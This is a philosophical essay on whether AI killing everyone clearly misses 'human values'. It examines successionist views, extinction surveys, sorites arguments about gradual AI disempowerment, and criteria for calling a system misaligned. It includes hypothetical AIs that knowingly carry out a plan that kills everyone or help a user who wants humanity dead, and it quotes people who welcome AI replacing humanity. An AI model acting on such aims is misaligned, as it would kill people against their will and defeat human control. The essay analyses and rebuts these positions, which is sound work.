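Carlsmith separates two fears that people who worry about AI tend to treat as one: that AIs will kill everyone, and that the AIs' values will steer the future. Human societies have very strong norms against killing, but it is less clear that the second outcome is wrong by itself. Carlsmith imagines a human sect whose members are law-abiding, kind and cooperative, and want to spend all their money on paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards, that is their own business. So the killing is the part of Y that most plainly conflicts with human values, and people can agree about that while disagreeing about whose values should steer the future.

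Some people who are not utilitarians would also welcome AI successors. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes people who want humanity to hand the world over to AI, even if this means human extinction. Samuel met staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at a gathering on the subject, and does not consider the view fringe.

The best-known defender of succession is probably Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". Yudkowsky and Soares quote him on another occasion asking his audience to imagine that AIs take over and "kill us all", and then asking, "is it so bad?" The writer David A. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to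 wipe out humanity, for a *Wall Street Journal* essay on what Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics", which Landymore discusses in *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Sutton's answer, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, begins, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

These statements come close to accepting the killing of everyone. But Sutton gave a longer account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, and it points in another direction. He argued there that succession is inevitable, in four steps:

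1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Even if all four steps are true, they don't make succession a hit, since people can be unable to prevent an outcome they hate. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Of these three, only inevitability has no bearing on whether the outcome meets a target.

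Sutton also says that we could regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. This appeals to something people value, because many parents hope their children will surpass them. But those parents don't want their children to kill them, and Sutton says that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to a digital species replacing humanity. A successor that people freely choose may be a hit on some readings, but that outcome differs from both Y and Z.

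### Readings on which Z might be a hit

The difference between Y and Z does not rebut people who would be glad if humanity left nothing behind. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991 among the groups that have openly called for extinction. It also describes a hypothetical future in which many people come to want humanity destroyed, some to punish it for genocide or for harming the environment, some to end human unhappiness, and some because they enjoy power. Whether Z is a clear miss depends on whether any of these motives gives an admissible reading of "human values".

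Someone who wants revenge on humanity, or power over it, is hardly describing what humanity values. Concern for the environment is a better candidate, but it doesn't support Z, because in Z the animals are gone too. A voluntary movement, judging by its name, wants people to choose extinction, whereas in Z the AI kills people who want to live.

On another reading, nothing matters except the absence of suffering, so Z is a perfect hit. This reading fits how people think about pain relief, but it also implies that a doctor may painlessly kill a healthy patient who wants to live, because the patient would otherwise have a few more headaches. That conflicts with almost everything people say about medicine and murder. A more moderate reading, on which suffering matters more than happiness, can avoid this implication, but it makes Z a hit only if it gives suffering so much extra weight that the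 same problem returns.

Intelligence is another candidate. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. If spreading intelligence is all that matters, whether or not the intelligence feels anything, Z could be a hit, provided that the AI then colonises the galaxy. But people don't admire intelligence to the exclusion of everything else. If only intelligence mattered, someone who could rescue only one thing from a fire should save a powerful chess computer before a baby.

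The hardest challenge to calling Z a clear miss combines an ordinary welfare reading with pessimism. If happiness and suffering count equally, and the lives that Z prevents would have contained more suffering than happiness, perhaps because of farmed animals, then ending all life improves the total. The full description of Z rules this out by stipulating that life on Earth would have been worth living. Someone who rejects the stipulation can try to settle the facts about welfare, though uncertainty about those facts is ignorance, not vagueness. Or they can ask whether a reading that adds up welfare and has no rule against killing is admissible. Carlsmith says it is debatable whether utilitarianism counts as a version of human values. Until one of these questions is settled, a thorough pessimist has a reason to doubt that Z is a clear miss.

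### A reading of human values or a rival to them

A vegan who thinks that nobody should eat beef can still accept that beef is part of Argentine cooking, because they are criticising the tradition rather than interpreting it. We can similarly ask whether people who welcome human extinction think that human values favour it, or that it would be good whatever human values favour.

Many successionists seem to mean the second. According to Samuel, they argue that even aligning AIs with human values is wrong, because the AIs may become our moral superiors. This makes sense only if they expect human values to conflict with what they want. They are therefore proposing a different target. They may be right that it is better, but an outcome that meets it can still clearly miss human values. The same applies to utilitarians who say that it hardly matters whether AIs share human preferences.

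Some defenders of succession appeal to human values, as Sutton does when he compares successors to offspring. We can't dismiss their interpretation of those values just because few people hold it. Opponents of slavery were once a small minority in many places, yet they could appeal to ideas of fairness and mercy that most people around them already accepted. A minority view therefore has a claim to be an admissible reading if it explains much of what people value elsewhere. Pride in one's children may support a reading on which successors matter greatly, but it doesn't support killing the parents.

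Two other readings of "human values" don't fit how people use the phrase. One includes whatever any human being values, so anything that pleases one person would be a hit, including every massacre that pleased the people who carried it out. The other requires an outcome to satisfy everyone, in which case nothing would be a hit.

### How the public judges extinction

Surveys can't settle which readings are admissible, but they do give evidence about what people value and why. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked three samples whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct within about a century:

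| Sample | People | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 185 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 2023 | 143 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, 2024 | 251 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

In the last sample, about 17 people answered "good". The researchers recruited all participants through online platforms, so the exact percentages may not hold for either country. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) had found that 143 of 183 Americans, or 78%, considered extinction bad. That study offered only "bad" and "not bad" as answers, which may be why its figure is higher.

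More than a fifth of every sample answered "neither", but that doesn't necessarily mean extinction is a borderline case. The question didn't say how people would die or what would come after them. Coleman and colleagues found that most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved a great deal of suffering, but others may have pictured something gentler. The question was also about whether extinction would be good or bad, so someone could answer "neither" because nobody would be left to mind, and still agree that an AI that killed everyone had failed to do what people wanted.

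The participants' reasons are more useful than the totals. Those they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. These concerns are quite different, and each counts against extinction, which is roughly what we would expect if extinction misses the target on many readings of it.

Schubert and colleagues also tried to separate the killing from the extinction. They asked British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Of the 257 participants, 213 (83%) ranked them in that order from best to worst. Among Oxford students, only 65 of 99 (66%) did. Those who chose a different order may have thought a smaller population would be an improvement, or may have misread the task.

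The researchers then asked those who gave the expected order which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% killed or between 80% and 100% killed. Only 23% of the British participants chose the second, which is the difference between some people surviving and extinction. In another group, which considered catastrophes that sterilized people but killed nobody, 47% chose the second. In an American sample the shares were 19% and 29%, a gap that was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate death and suffering. If so, much of what people object to in extinction is the killing, and they would object to that almost as strongly if some people survived.

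People may find it harder to agree on which future would meet human values. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that respondents do not regard Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable. So an AI developer can be quite sure that killing everyone would miss human values and still have little idea which future would meet them.

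### Whether "human extinction" is itself vague

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two ways humanity might end. People might build AIs that displace them, or they might transform themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres, a critic of both, regards the second as a kind of extinction too, because a "posthuman" species would replace ours. But some who favour it see it as survival. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who argues that people will survive superintelligence only if they merge with machines.

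Some of this disagreement comes from ambiguity. "Human" can mean a member of a biological species, or it can mean people and whatever they turn into. On the biological meaning, uploaded minds are not human. But that meaning doesn't settle whether altered descendants are human, because if they change gradually, there may be no generation that is clearly the first non-human one. The phrase "human extinction" is therefore vague as well as ambiguous.

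Fortunately, we don't have to decide what counts as extinction in order to judge these outcomes:

| Outcome | Is humanity extinct? | Does someone kill the people now alive? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and leaves nothing that feels | yes | yes |
| People freely stop having children, and the last of them die of old age | yes | no |
| People alter their descendants over many generations | unclear | no |
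| An AI uploads everyone by force, destroying their brains | unclear | unclear |
| An AI kills all but a thousand people | no | yes, nearly all |

The second outcome is clearly extinction, but it is a hit on a reading that respects people's choices. The last outcome is not extinction, yet it is about as clear a miss as the first. So Z is a clear miss mainly because the AI kills people who want to live.

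Sutton said on the podcast that "it's our choice" whether to consider AIs part of humanity. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, replied that Nazis were humans too, and that we would still worry about handing power to them. We may be free to define "humanity" to include AIs, but calling a successor human doesn't make its conduct acceptable. If we agreed to count the AIs in Z as human, humanity would not be extinct, but everyone now alive would still have died against their will.

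"Killing everyone now alive" has borderline cases of its own. The forced upload is one, because people disagree about whether a perfect copy of someone's mind is that person. This difficulty doesn't arise in Z, because the AI keeps no copies.

Some people also object that everyone now alive will die within about a century anyway, so being killed by AI would not be much worse than dying of old age. Even if they are right, an early death that an AI imposes on people who want to live goes against their wishes and takes away their control over their lives.

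### From a clear miss to a misaligned system

If an AI helped to bring about Z, the outcome is a clear miss, but this doesn't by itself show that the AI was misaligned. Großmann distinguishes two senses of the word. A system is misaligned in the first sense if it departs from a target that someone specified, whether or not harm follows, and in the second if it had harmful consequences. Großmann warns against the second sense with claim C1a, that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone. If every disaster counts as misalignment, the word just labels failures without explaining them. It is also unclear how long we should wait for the consequences. The AI in Großmann's Transformer example might look aligned in 2020 and misaligned in 2050, though nothing about it had changed.

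Courts have a similar problem with negligence. They are supposed to ask what a person could have known at the time, not whether things turned out badly. Three ways in which an AI might contribute to everyone's death show how much this matters:

- A company asks an AI to increase production. The AI works out that its plan will kill everyone and carries it out anyway.
- A person who wants humanity dead asks an AI for help, and the AI provides it.
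- An AI helps a drug company to adjust how a protein binds to its target. Years later a new pathogen turns out to rely on a very similar interaction, and someone uses the research to make it deadlier.

The first AI is misaligned by any reasonable standard, even if it has no ill will toward anyone. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which has a use for the atoms in people's bodies. The second AI does exactly what its user intends, so whether it is misaligned depends on whether its target was the user's wishes or human values. In the third case, adapted from Großmann, helping the company may be entirely harmless as far as anyone can tell at the time. If so, that AI was not misaligned, even though the result was terrible.

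Großmann is right that we can't determine from the outcome alone which of these happened, but the outcome can still be evidence. A system might kill many people by accident, but killing everyone, including submarine crews and researchers in Antarctica, would probably take either a sustained effort or something that destroyed the conditions for life everywhere. A capable AI would likely foresee either one. Investigators would also need to know what the AI's developers had asked for, what it could have predicted, and whether it had a safer way to do its task.

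Großmann's worry about hindsight also applies less to extinction than to other outcomes. After most disasters, people can convince themselves that they had always meant to rule out what happened. But developers can write "do not kill everyone" into a target today, and hardly anyone would dispute it. They also have to judge extinction in advance, because nobody would survive to judge it afterwards. And if a target excludes killing everyone, an AI that tries to kill everyone is misaligned even if someone switches it off before anyone is hurt.

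## Answering arguments that move by small steps

Some people who call extinction a clear miss may still feel pressure to accept it when an argument moves gradually. They agree that one world is acceptable, then that a very slightly different world is too, and after enough steps they seem to have agreed to a world with nobody left in it.

### A thousand steps to extinction

Imagine 1,001 worlds, numbered from 0 to 1,000. In world 0, people thrive and make all the important decisions. From each world to the next, the share of these decisions made by AI systems rises by 0.1 percentage points, so people make 99.9% of them in world 1, 50% in world 500 and none in world 1,000. As people lose influence, they also lose food, land and energy, and fewer of them survive. In world 1,000, the last people have died, although they wanted to live.

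The population has to fall gradually from world to world. If everyone were comfortable in world 999 and dead in world 1,000, the last step would be too large for the worlds to form a sorites series.

If "acceptable" means that a world accords with human values, the argument runs:

1. World 0 is acceptable.
2. For every n from 0 to 999, if world n is acceptable, so is world n + 1.
3. So world 1,000 is acceptable.

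The second premise expresses tolerance, and it is tempting. It would be strange to say that a human share of 73.4% is fine and 73.3% is a failure. But we can also start from the other end:

1. World 1,000 is not acceptable.
2. For every n from 0 to 999, if world n + 1 is not acceptable, neither is world n.
3. So world 0 is not acceptable.

The two tolerance premises are logically equivalent. Each rules out only an acceptable world right before an unacceptable one. So the premise that seemed to show that extinction is acceptable can also be used to show that a world in which people thrive is unacceptable. By itself it implies only that all 1,001 worlds have the same status. Anyone who uses it to defend world 1,000 needs a separate reason to trust their verdict on world 0 more than their verdict on world 1,000. It makes more sense to keep both verdicts and give up the premise.

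This can feel like cheating, because each step is so hard to deny. Williams (2013) explains why the steps are hard to deny in *Decision making under indeterminacy*. Suppose the admissible readings put the boundary in a thousand different places, one for each step. "World 437 is acceptable and world 438 is not" is then true on only one reading in a thousand, so people will almost always deny it. They will deny the same claim about every other pair for the same reason, even though on each reading one of the thousand denials is wrong.

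People who insist that there is no sharp line may also mean something weaker. Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent?*, suggests expressing a word's vagueness using "definitely". Here, that means that no definitely acceptable world comes right before a definitely unacceptable one. This is true as long as there are borderline worlds in between, but we can infer from it only that a world right before a definitely unacceptable one is not definitely acceptable, so we can conclude nothing about world 1,000.

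### Where the theories find the fault

Epistemicists and supervaluationists both call the tolerance premise false, because they accept that some acceptable world comes right before an unacceptable one. Epistemicists think one particular step is false, though nobody can find out which. Supervaluationists think no particular step is false, although the steps in the borderline stretch are not true either.

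Degree theorists hold that each step is slightly less than completely true. On one standard rule, "if p, then q" falls short of complete truth by however much less true q is than p. If "this world is acceptable" falls evenly from degree 1 in world 0 to degree 0 in world 1,000, every step is true to degree 0.999. Each inference can lower the conclusion's degree of truth by 0.001, so a thousand inferences can lower it from 1 to 0. Some degree theorists conclude that the argument is valid but has premises that are not fully true. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, require a valid argument's conclusion to be at least as true as its least true premise. They call this argument invalid because its conclusion has degree 0 while its premises all have degree 0.999 or more.

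Contextualists think that the standard for applying a vague word shifts as people use it. Diana Raffman, who once defended a view of this kind, held that when we compare two neighbouring worlds as a pair, we rightly put them in the same category, but our standard may shift when we move to the next pair. Each comparison can therefore be correct, but the argument needs a single standard throughout. Raffman later proposed that a vague word has many permissible stopping places. One competent speaker may stop saying "acceptable" at world 640 and another at world 655. Both draw an arbitrary distinction between two neighbours, and neither makes a mistake. On this view, people wrongly conclude that nobody may draw such a distinction because any such distinction is arbitrary.

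### Having to answer at every step

In what philosophers call a forced march, someone must judge each case in the series in order. Suppose a parliament votes every week on whether AI may take over another tenth of a percentage point of the important decisions. Members must vote yes or no and cannot answer "borderline". They begin by voting yes. If they ever vote no, they will reject a world almost exactly like the one they approved the week before, and they will find it hard to say why. So they feel great pressure to keep voting yes.

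Williams has a simple model of this pressure. Suppose worlds up to 600 are clearly acceptable, worlds from 700 are clearly unacceptable, and the 99 worlds in between are borderline. The boundary can fall in 100 places, which gives 100 readings. Under Williams's rule for borderline cases, a member votes at random, and the chance of a yes vote equals the share of readings on which the world is acceptable. Each vote also removes the readings that conflict with it, so earlier votes restrict later ones.

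| World | Chance of yes if members consider it alone | Chance of yes if they have approved every earlier world |
|---|---|---|
| 601 | 99% | 99% |
| 650 | 50% | 98% |
| 691 | 9% | 90% |
| 699 | 1% | 50% |
| 700 | 0% | 0% |

World 691 is nearly a clear miss. Members who considered it alone would reject it 90% of the time, but after approving 90 borderline worlds they would approve it 90% of the time, though the chance of approving all 90 is only 10%. The same effect occurs in the other direction. Members who started from extinction and rejected every world down to 610 would have a 90% chance of rejecting world 609, even though they would approve it 91% of the time if they considered it alone.

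Williams admits that the chances near the end may be too high. The model also doesn't fit Raffman's observation that people who finally switch to "no" often take back their last few "yes" answers. A parliament that stopped at world 660 might soon feel that it should have stopped at 650. The model rules this out because it makes every vote consistent with the earlier ones.

Even so, it gives a good reason to distrust approvals that people reach step by step, since they depend on where the steps began. A judge should consider a world by itself, or compare it with the first world in the row instead of the previous one. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for a person who keeps taking advice from an AI. It takes what the person could originally have attained without the adviser and subtracts what they can now expect, valued by their original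 goals. If each of a thousand pieces of advice removes a thousandth of the original amount, the measure eventually shows a total loss, though no single piece made a noticeable difference. The paper leaves changes in the person's goals to future work, and people whose goals have changed may reject the old ones as a standard.

The parliament may still ask why it should stop here and not a week later. There may be no reason to prefer world 660 to world 661, but there is a good reason to stop somewhere before world 700, and that requires stopping at some particular world.

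### When the world itself moves by small steps

The row of worlds is imaginary, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the real world could move along something like it without a single decisive advance in AI or an AI that seeks power. Companies that leave decisions to AI outcompete companies that don't. States that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to their citizens, as is already true of some states that live on oil. People might lose influence but stay fairly rich, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Or they might lose the means to meet even basic needs, which is absolute disempowerment and could end in extinction.

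Kulveit and colleagues take it that institutions now serve people fairly well and that extinction would be a catastrophe, and they argue that ordinary incentives could lead from one to the other by small steps. This is a prediction, so challenging it requires evidence about causes. It isn't a sorites argument, since they don't infer that the last world is acceptable because the first one is.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of this type include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so history may branch or reverse before it reaches the end of the row. Kulveit and colleagues had expected the question of why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that the pressures reinforce each other. For example, companies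 that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. This disagreement is about how likely world 1,000 is and has no bearing on whether it is acceptable.

Kulveit and colleagues list the location of the "key thresholds or tipping points" as an open question. A vague boundary doesn't rule out such points, because a tipping point is different from the boundary of a word. For someone in a canoe above a waterfall, "too close" is vague, yet there may be a fairly exact place beyond which nobody could paddle hard enough to get back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes this kind of irreversibility in its definition of permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, and that need not be a loss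 at all.

The share of decisions that people make may be the wrong thing to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sorites series must run along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, as the number of grains does for "heap". Suppose that in one world people make 20% of the important decisions and can take back any of the others whenever they like. In another they make 60% and can never recover the rest. Many would prefer the first, although it comes later in a series ordered from more human decisions to fewer.

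It is also hard to tell how far along we are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants on a large scale and found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users seemed to follow word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, though the cause is uncertain. This suggests that some individuals lean heavily on AI, but it doesn't show what share of civilisation's important decisions has been handed to AI. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may go undetected until people have ceded authority, and suggests long-term studies to catch them earlier.

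A recent theory of the sorites paradox offers some indirect support for that suggestion. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (Tzouvaras, 2026) holds that nobody who watches a slow change without interruption ever sees the moment when a vague word starts to apply. An observer's verdict changes only across a gap in watching. The theory seems doubtful as a general solution, because the paradox also arises when all 1,001 worlds are on paper in front of us. But it fits the experience of seeing a friend after ten years and noticing how much they have aged. People who compare AI's influence only with last month's may need to compare it with an older record.

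### When it is fair to ask for a relevant difference

If we condemn one thing and accept another, people can fairly ask us to name a difference that matters between the two. Small-step arguments often look like this request, so people who have learned to distrust the sorites may dismiss the request along with the arguments.

The economist Robin Hanson makes the request of Yudkowsky and Soares. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) takes them to argue that how a mind was trained is a poor guide to what it will want in new circumstances, so the AIs that people start today will end up with strange aims and kill us to achieve them. He objects that this would "prove way too much", because it applies to any descendants who change. Culture and natural selection will change our human descendants too, so if unpredictable change is enough to condemn AIs, it also condemns those descendants.

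Hanson's objection rests on the claim that AIs and human descendants share the feature that was supposed to matter, not on a row of intermediate cases, so the right response is to look for another feature. Hanson considers two, that AIs may change faster and that human desires are less pliable, and finds neither convincing. An unsigned comment below the post proposes a third. People who care about fun and happiness can deliberately raise or build others who care about the same things, whereas random changes are likely to destroy what they value, just as random changes to an engine's blueprint would ruin the engine. This is the right sort of difference, although Hanson could reply that nobody is steering human culture very carefully either.

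The most obvious difference is whether the successors kill people who want to live. Hanson argues that the reasoning that predicts AIs would do this also predicts that human descendants would, which most people find hard to believe. We could distrust the reasoning, as Hanson does, or conclude that we know things about human descendants that we don't know about AIs. Either way, the question is about what AIs and human descendants would do, not about vagueness.

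The objection becomes a sorites only if someone adds that values change by degrees, that no line separates ordinary change from an AI that cares about nothing we care about, and that anyone who accepts ordinary change must also accept such an AI. A comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* addresses a caricature of this kind, on which we can't preserve our values anyway and so should be "pretty ok with being murdered". The comment points out that Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat human-like and to keep much of what they get from us. Hanson is therefore making a claim about how far AIs' values will be from ours, not arguing that the distance doesn't matter.

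A difference of degree can be relevant if it is large enough. In an exchange from Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Katja worries about AIs that "just want to make profit", and Robin replies that people already want to make a profit. But people also want friends, sleep and healthy children, while Katja is worried about AIs that want only profit.

We can tell the two kinds of argument apart by removing the intermediate cases and checking whether the argument still has any force. Hanson's objection does, so it deserves an answer. The argument from world 0 to world 1,000 depends entirely on those cases, because nobody would infer "everybody is dead" directly from "people thrive".

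Carlsmith's essay "An even deeper atheism" explores a slide in the opposite direction. Suppose I distrust AIs with great power because their values differ from mine. Other people's values differ from mine too, sometimes as much as a universe full of bliss differs from an empty one. If any difference disqualifies them, I should trust only myself. But my values may change if I read a book or fall in love, so perhaps I should trust only myself as I am now. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than an AI whose only goal is paperclips.

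If the slide depends on tolerance, it is the backward argument again. It starts from an AI that nobody should trust and concludes, step by step, that nobody should trust anyone. By the same reasoning, we could start from a trustworthy friend and conclude that we should trust the AI. But Carlsmith also asks a question that doesn't depend on the intermediate cases. People differ from each other less than they differ from AIs, "but how much less is necessary?" An answer doesn't have to give an exact amount, but it does have to give some reason to think that the differences between people are small enough. That reason has to hold for people with enormous power, since strong optimisation might turn a seemingly small step in values into a large difference in outcomes.

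The steps from world 0 to world 1,000 also look smaller than they are. Each reduces the human share of decisions by only a tenth of a percentage point, but about eight billion people die over the thousand steps. That is an average of eight million deaths per step, which is not too small to matter. Even if we used eight billion steps with one death each, a single death would matter in a way that losing a single hair does not, and someone who objects to the first killing would have a principled reason to stop there. It would still be vague whether the world as a whole accords with human values after that death, and after the next.

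### "Clear miss" has no sharp edge either

In the parliament example, the clear misses began exactly at world 700, which was too precise. If a tenth of a point can't separate acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones, it is hard to see how it could separate borderline worlds from clear misses. So there should also be borderline cases of "clear miss", then of "clearly a clear miss", and so on without end. Sorting the worlds into more groups doesn't help, because the same problem arises at the boundaries of each new group.

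A critic can try to use this to argue that there are no clear misses. The crude version is another sorites: world 650 is not a clear miss, one step never turns a world that isn't a clear miss into one that is, and so world 1,000 is not a clear miss. We can answer this as before, by running the argument backwards from world 1,000 to "prove" that world 650 is a clear miss.

Wright has a more serious version, which uses the careful formulation with "definitely" that was harmless earlier. Applied to the row of worlds, it goes like this:

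1. Definitely, no world that is definitely not a definite miss comes right before a world that is definitely a definite miss. (This is meant to capture the idea that "definite miss" has no sharp edge.)
2. Suppose that world n is definitely not a definite miss.
3. Suppose also that world n + 1 is a definite miss.
4. Then world n + 1 is definitely a definite miss. This uses a rule that Wright calls DEF: whatever follows from premises that all begin with "definitely" is itself definitely true.
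5. Steps 2 and 4 contradict step 1. So if step 2 is right, step 3 is wrong, and world n + 1 is not a definite miss.
6. We derived this from steps 1 and 2, which both begin with "definitely". By DEF again, world n + 1 is definitely not a definite miss.

The status in step 2 therefore passes from each world to the next. If world 650 is definitely not a definite miss, repeating the argument 350 times gives the same result for world 1,000, in which everyone is dead.

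The proof works equally well for "bald" and "heap", so it would rule out clear cases of nearly everything. Wright argues instead that we must either find fault with the first step or with DEF, or accept that higher-order vagueness is itself paradoxical. In *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness* (2010), Wright goes on to question whether the usual reasons for believing in an endless hierarchy of borderline cases are good enough.

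Mark Sainsbury objected to DEF on the grounds that each further "definitely" might set a higher standard, so a world could be a definite miss without being definitely a definite miss. Wright replied that the proof applies the rule only to statements we are taking to be true, and that Sainsbury gives no reason why adding "definitely" to a true statement should make it less true. Epistemicists can give a reason, because they hold that each further "definitely" requires another margin for error. A world just inside the edge of the definite misses has room for only one margin, so step 4 then fails near that edge and the proof does not reach world 1,000.

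A drawback of this reply is that even extinction may not count as a definite miss at every level. Suppose the definite misses begin around world 700 and each further "definitely" moves that starting point 20 worlds along the row. Fifteen more move it to world 1,000, the end of the row, and a sixteenth moves it past the end, so not even extinction qualifies. If the margins shrink, however, extinction can be a definite miss at every level. With margins of 20, 10, 5 and so on, the total never reaches 40, so every world from 740 onwards is a definite miss however many times we repeat "definitely".

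I know of no way to establish which pattern is right, or even that the levels go on for ever. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* discusses Williamson's argument that a sentence still vague at the second level must be vague at every level, and finds it unpersuasive. But even if Williamson is right, having some doubtful cases at every level doesn't make every case doubtful.

We also don't need sixteen levels to judge an outcome. We can assert that extinction misses human values if it is a definite miss. To call it a *clear* miss, we need a second level, and to defend that claim against a doubter we may need a third. World 705 would fail at the second level, so a careful judge would treat it as borderline. World 1,000 passes all three with plenty of room to spare, whichever assumption about the margins we use.

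Sainsbury thinks vague words have no boundaries at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that falling under a vague word is more like being drawn to a magnetic pole than fitting into a pigeonhole. On this view, we recognise a clear miss by how close it is to the plainest examples, such as a world in which everyone has died against their will.

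## How much fuzziness would defeat the notion of misalignment

Extinction can be a clear miss even though "clear miss" has no sharp edge, because extinction is far from the doubtful cases. A critic might reply that if the target were fuzzy enough, with enough admissible readings, even extinction might be a doubtful case, and then nothing would be a clear miss.

### What a new reading can take away

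For each admissible reading r, let M(r) be the set of outcomes that miss on r. With the three earlier readings of "human values" (welfare, wishes and control) and the four outcomes W, X, Y and Z, these sets are:

- M(R1) = {Z}
- M(R2) = {Y, Z}
- M(R3) = {X, Y, Z}

The clear misses are the outcomes that belong to every set. Here the only one is Z, in which AI kills everyone and no being that can feel remains. If we admit another reading, an outcome has to belong to one more set to stay a clear miss, so new readings can remove clear misses but never add any. The same is true of clear hits.

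The number of readings matters much less than what they imply. A thousand new readings on which Z is a miss change nothing, while a single reading on which Z is a hit makes Z borderline. What this does to the notion of misalignment depends on which clear cases remain:

| Situation | What happens to the notion |
|---|---|
| Some outcomes are borderline | It works as well as "bald" or "heap" |
| No outcome is a clear hit | Nobody can show that an AI is perfectly aligned, but an AI can still clearly miss |
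| Clear misses exist, but no AI is likely to cause one | It makes sense but has little use |
| No outcome is a clear miss | It fails as a yes-or-no notion |
| The target has no consistent reading | Every outcome is a clear hit and a clear miss |

A vague target can easily have clear misses but no clear hits. Suppose one admissible reading requires people to leave wild nature alone. W, in which people thrive and are in charge, presumably misses on this reading, because thriving people build farms and roads. None of the four outcomes is then a clear hit, but Z is still a clear miss because the AI in Z kills the animals too.

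A notion can have little use without being mistaken. A town's ban on pet tigers makes sense even if nobody there wants a tiger. Similarly, the notion of misalignment would have little use if AI were never going to cause a clear miss, but it would still make sense. Whether AI will cause one is a question about AI, and vagueness has no bearing on it. Even if no clear miss ever happens, that may be because developers used the notion to avoid one.

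The last row of the table looks odd, but it follows from the definition. Someone with no children can truthfully say that all their children are doctors, and also that none of them are. Similarly, if there are no admissible readings, Z misses on all of them and also hits on all of them. The same holds for W, so the test can no longer distinguish a hit from a miss.

A target that makes incompatible demands need not defeat the notion of misalignment. Some people want a future with no sentient beings, and others want one with very many happy beings. If we combine these demands into one target, every outcome misses it, so calling an outcome a miss is uninformative. But if we treat them as two readings of the target, we can still learn something by checking whether an outcome fails on both. A future with a few beings who are all in pain would, for example.

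### Adding a reading on which only intelligence matters

To see how a clear miss can disappear, we can add a fourth reading:

- R4: the growth of intelligence, whether or not the intelligence feels anything.

Suppose that in W people keep AI at a level they can supervise, while in the other three outcomes AI goes on improving itself and spreads to other stars.

| Outcome | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Verdict without R4 | Verdict with R4 |
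|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: people thrive and are in charge | hit | hit | hit | miss | clear hit | borderline |
| X: people are content, but AI decides everything | hit | hit | miss | hit | borderline | borderline |
| Y: happy artificial minds replace everyone | hit | miss | miss | hit | borderline | borderline |
| Z: nothing that feels remains | miss | miss | miss | hit | clear miss | borderline |

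Adding R4 makes all four outcomes in the table borderline, but R4 counts an outcome as a hit only if intelligence grows. If an AI kills every person and animal and then breaks down, the outcome is a miss on all four readings. The critic could make it a hit by adding a fifth reading, on which only the absence of suffering matters. But if an AI keeps everyone alive in constant pain and never improves itself, the outcome is a miss on all five. To eliminate every clear miss, the critic needs, for each possible outcome, an admissible reading that counts it as a hit.

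The critic also has to show that R4 is admissible. According to Dummett's *Wang's Paradox* (1975), an admissible way of making a vague statement precise must keep it true wherever it was definitely true and false wherever it was definitely false. We can't use Z to show that R4 breaks this condition, because Z's status is what we are trying to settle. But R4 also gets ordinary cases wrong. It implies that a nurse who relieves a dying patient's pain does nothing that people value, and that parents who care about their child's happiness as well as the child's cleverness misunderstand their own values.

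The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the film director Alfred Hitchcock, who said that all actors are children. He was applying "child" to people who clearly are not children. The remark may be apt, but it doesn't settle any borderline cases of "child". Someone who says that humanity really values intelligence may be doing much the same. According to the encyclopedia, we judge ways of making a word precise by whether they are simple, conservative and fruitful. R4 is very simple, and it might be fruitful for an engineer who finds intelligence easier to measure than welfare. But it is not at all conservative, because it overturns many settled judgements.

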